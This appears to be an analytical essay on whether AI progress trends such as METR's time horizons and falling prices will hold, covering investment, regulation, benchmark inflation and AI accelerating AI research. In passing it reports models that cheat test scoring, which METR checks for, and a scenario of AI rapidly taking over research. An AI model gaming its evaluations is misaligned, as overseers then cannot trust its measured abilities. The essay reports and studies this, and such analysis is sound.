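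*METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup to increased spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies could raise this spending very fast while it was a small part of their budgets. The commentary therefore predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once it had become a larger share. The November 2026 figures show no such slowdown yet.

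### A 13-fold fall in price

Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. In *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, Roodman estimated that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example of how quickly AI prices can fall. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 750-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

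They also calculate that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing power, which must mean that its price halves six times as often. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate finding that performance per dollar grows 49% a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware then explains only about a sixth of the fall in AI's price. The rest has to come from things like smaller models, better training and lower profit margins.

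Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for the quality of each model. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved annually. Prices for the same models, tracked over time without the adjustment, fell by only about 10% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate so much more text while reasoning that the extra text cancels buyers' savings on each word. Earlier estimates differed just as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites price falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

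These results need not contradict each other. Roodman measures the lowest cost of matching an old level of performance, and for somebody who needs only that level, the cost does fall 13-fold a year. A company that always buys the best model for its hardest work may save nothing. Moore's law had the same kind of ambiguity.

### How fame could speed the trends up

The most obvious way a widely watched measure could sustain its own trend is by attracting investment. A steeply climbing graph may persuade people to pay for more computing, which makes the graph climb further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increased its spending on computing from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

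But rising sales could explain this even if the graphs had no effect. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing. This is the demand explanation that Bloom and his co-authors preferred for chips, and none of these figures is evidence that investors acted on a published trend. To measure the effect of fame, we would need the response function, in this case what companies would have spent if METR had reported a doubling every two years.

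Competition is easier to document, although its link to the graph is just as uncertain. When METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company in that position has the same reason not to slow down as a chip maker had in the 1990s, because its rivals would gain.

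If companies trained their models for METR's tasks, the measured trend would rise faster than useful ability. METR takes precautions, such as keeping some tasks private and checking for models that cheat the scoring. Less-watched tests are a useful comparison because companies have little reason to train for them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a smaller machine-learning benchmark and finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months from 2023 to early 2026. METR's figure since 2023 is 4.3 months. I would expect a larger gap if companies were training specifically for METR's tasks.

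Both tests, however, consist of work that a program can score, which is where reinforcement learning works best, so the inflation may affect all such tests at once. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

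Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI work inside the companies. He found that, for the same models, benchmarks implied a horizon (the length of task a model can complete) at 80% reliability that was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 2026, benchmarks implied a horizon of almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's estimate for real work was about 12 minutes. That estimate had grown much more slowly since June than the benchmarks predicted.

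For this, Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's combined index into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Critics have questioned that index and whether some of the companies' internal tasks were possible at all. Those objections could shrink the 33-fold gap considerably, but they would still leave much of it unexplained. METR had already found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

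### How fame could slow them down

Alarm about a trend may lead governments to restrain it, and publicity about the pace of AI has produced demands for government action. In response to METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged Congress to obtain the unredacted version and supported a call to subpoena the company. The doubling time in METR's graph still got shorter through 2025 and 2026, so any rules in force were too weak or too recent to visibly slow progress, though it might have been even faster without them.

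Rules on chip exports have a clearer target, since they are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The rules may have contributed to this gap, but one site isn't enough to tell how much. METR's graph can't have prompted the original American restrictions, which date from 2022, before it was published. Holding back Chinese companies affects a graph of the world's best models only if Chinese models would otherwise have been the best.

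Deliberate restraint would require companies to act on what they measure. One of Anthropic's policies sets a threshold, which the company meets when AI speeds up progress to twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The policy makes a measured rate of progress part of a company's own rules, which Moore's law never was. But Anthropic's computing budget shows no sign of restraint.

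A company could also keep improving its best models without releasing them. METR's graph covers public models, so it would then show a slowdown that hadn't happened inside the company. Someone watching only the graph couldn't distinguish this from a real slowdown.

Shortages are the best-documented of these brakes. The AI boom helped push up memory prices in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. If a forecast of fast progress leads everyone to order chips at once, chips become more expensive, so the forecast is partly self-defeating. This effect has been weak so far. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's measure, and computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

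### Is there a roadmap for AI?

Chip makers kept to their timetable partly by sharing it with each other, as they did at their 1992 roadmap workshop. Anthropic's redactions do nearly the opposite, because they withhold information. AI's closest equivalents to a roadmap are METR's graph and scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes AI rapidly taking over research. These give a rate or some dates, but they don't divide up the work or specify what suppliers should build.

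AI developers may also need a roadmap less than chip makers did. Chip makers and their suppliers had to be ready at the same time, but a developer with enough chips can train its next model whether or not its rivals are ready. AI does depend on factories and data centres that take long preparation, but the chip industry's roadmaps and Nvidia's product announcements already provide dates for that.

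This makes METR's trend less likely to work as a target the way Moore's law did. As in the earlier example of two chip makers, shared expectations set the pace only when a company does worse by moving ahead of the others, but an AI company that gets ahead can sell its better model at once.

### Smooth trends and sudden effects

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about whether AI progress should be smooth. Christiano expects gradual progress wherever many people are working hard to improve something valuable, because if a large improvement were within easy reach, somebody would already have made part of it. In his view, new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace and attract investment as they improve, so observers can see them catching up well before they overtake the old ones. He accepts that small, neglected fields can produce surprises,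 but thinks these surprises account for little of total progress.

Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that if AI can eventually transform the economy, slightly worse AI should come first and have large effects of its own.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that some processes absorb sudden events and still produce a smooth curve. He gave world output as an example, saying it "wants to stay on a track". He denied that AI's impact has to be like this. He thought a powerful enough AI could leave the track, and nothing would push it back. He also thought that weaker AI might barely affect output before then, because regulation and slow adoption would delay its effects. For example, companies could already design a vaccine in a day, so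 designing one in an hour would save almost no time.

In his examples, small differences in technology produce large differences in effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI methods but broke the trend in playing strength. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have had far less than a tenth of humans' impact.

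Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build an economy, and that abilities nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. People building AI are trying to make it useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve more evenly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said it shows that AI could differ from evolution, but not that its progress will be smooth.

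Five years later, measured abilities look more like Christiano's picture. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but that no very large jump had followed. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but the best model managed only two or three hours. Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about impact, though, and he too expected ordinary economic growth until very late, so a straight line on METR's graph doesn't show which of them is right.

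Moore's law describes a quantity that returns to its trend, because unusually fast progress makes chips harder to improve. This effect would no longer keep AI progress on trend if better models added research effort faster than the problems got harder.

### AI that does AI research

This possibility is the strongest reason to expect the rate itself to change, and it reopens the dispute over whether progress depends on time or on research effort. The most important evidence for the possibility is METR's report on Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. The measure was Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which included unreleased Anthropic models.

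*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must improve algorithms if total progress doubles. Suppose that training computation improves models at a rate c and better algorithms improve them at a rate s, so that total progress is c + s. If the total doubles and c stays the same, algorithms must improve at c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times their old rate. That is three times as fast if the two had contributed equally, or 2.5 times if algorithms had contributed twice as much as computation. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup, Cotra used two to three times.

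Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so Cotra assumed that output grows with the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing. Tripling output without extra computing then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. She raised the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelve times.

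The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it seems. If her formula gave labour a weight of one-third instead of one-half, two to three times the output would need 8 to 27 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Staff are also poor judges of how much they would have done without help. But she is right that when labour is only one of several inputs, researchers have to speed up by much more than progress does.

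If each better model speeds up research on the next, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument.

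The public figures can also be read less dramatically, with much of the gain coming at once with Mythos, a new and more capable line of Claude models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the data quite well. Mowshowitz thinks a jump without faster progress afterwards was a defensible reading of the results for public models, but not once the unreleased ones are included.

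A one-time jump in progress and a lasting increase in its rate lead to very different forecasts. If a jump equals six months of progress, every later milestone comes six months early and the old rate continues. If the rate has doubled, two years of progress at the old pace take one year, and the gap from the old trend keeps growing.

Tests of whole pieces of work give reasons for doubt. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees. AI research also involves choosing questions and judging results, and models did poorly at similar work in METR's November tests. These tests don't refute the report on Anthropic, because AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people do the judging. But the less AI helps with judging, the more judging will limit the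 speed of the rest of the research.

Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Models released in 2027 will be a better test than any current argument. If Mythos was mostly a single jump, progress on Anthropic's index should fall back toward its earlier rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, progress should rise to well over twice that rate.
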